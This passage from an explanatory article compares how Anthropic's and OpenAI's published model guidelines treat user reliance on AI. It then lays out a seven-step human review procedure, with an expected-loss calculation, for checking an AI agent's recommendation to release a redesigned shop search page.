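AI companies have published rules on how their models should handle reliance. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The constitution also says Claude should offer balanced perspectives and encourage independent thinking. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec address reliance mainly through honesty. They say models should express uncertainty and shouldn't steer users towards an agenda,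 including by selective emphasis. Where they deal with dependence directly, they focus mainly on emotional reliance.

Anthropic's test fits over-reliance at work more closely but is harder to apply, because a manager may not object to her reliance on the AI until a release has failed. OpenAI's rule on selective emphasis would count against an agent that left out the case for another method. A model could follow either document and still recommend a release before asking what the user thinks. Both companies revise these documents, so an organisation should read the current versions and test how a model behaves on the organisation's own decisions.

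### A review procedure for one rollout

Suppose a shop has shown its redesigned search page to a random 2% of customers for two weeks, and an AI agent recommends releasing it to everyone. The product manager first decides how much review the release deserves. If 5% of such recommendations turn out badly, and a bad release wastes 200 hours of staff time, the expected loss is:

0.05 × 200 = 10 hours

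A two-hour review is worthwhile if it prevents more than a fifth of that loss. The same calculation for a "low risk" change to the booking tool gave an expected loss of 80 seconds, so that change should get automated tests and a quick way to roll it back instead of the procedure below.

| Step | What happens | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the test in advance | Before seeing any results, the manager writes that sales after returns must rise and that errors must not double for any group of customers | Indirect: in the farm trial, choices of method largely predicted the final recommendation |
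| 2. Record a first view | She reads the results without the recommendation and writes "hold, because most returns haven't arrived" | Mixed: it helped in 2021 but not in the trial by Schlicker and colleagues |
| 3. Ask for the alternatives | The agent reports that sales are up 2% before returns and 0.3% after the returns so far, and makes the case for holding as well as releasing | Plausible, with little direct testing |
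| 4. Check something the numbers could miss | She tries the page with a screen reader and can't open the filter menu | Fairly good: people in the maze experiments rejected more wrong advice when checking was easy |
| 5. Get a second opinion | A colleague who knows the search code, but didn't work on the page, reads the results without the recommendation | Partial: Paraspatki and colleagues found more discussion and more abandoned changes, but reported no effect on incidents |
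| 6. Decide and record why | She writes "fix the menu, then release to 10%", and would also have written a reason for accepting the agent's advice | Indirect: the log makes reliance measurable, but no trial has separated its effect from Meta's other changes |
| 7. Release in stages | Software widens the release if measurements stay normal, and the manager checks returns again after a month | Good for common, fast faults; weak for rare or slow ones |

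The order of the steps matters. If the manager read the recommendation before step 1, she might choose whichever measure of sales supported it. If her colleague read it before step 5, their agreement would be weaker evidence about the page. The fourth step deserves the most time, because a broken menu that affects few customers could easily go unnoticed in the sales figures.

The manager can benefit from the review even if she accepts the agent's advice. If the menu had worked and sales after returns had met her test, she could have released the page to everyone in stages, with a record of what had changed her mind since step 2.

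After 50 such reviews, the shop can compare first views, recommendations and final decisions with what happened after each release, and drop the steps that rarely make a difference. For example, if the second opinion never changed a decision in those reviews, it probably changes fewer than 6% of decisions, and the shop could keep it only for releases that would be hard to undo.
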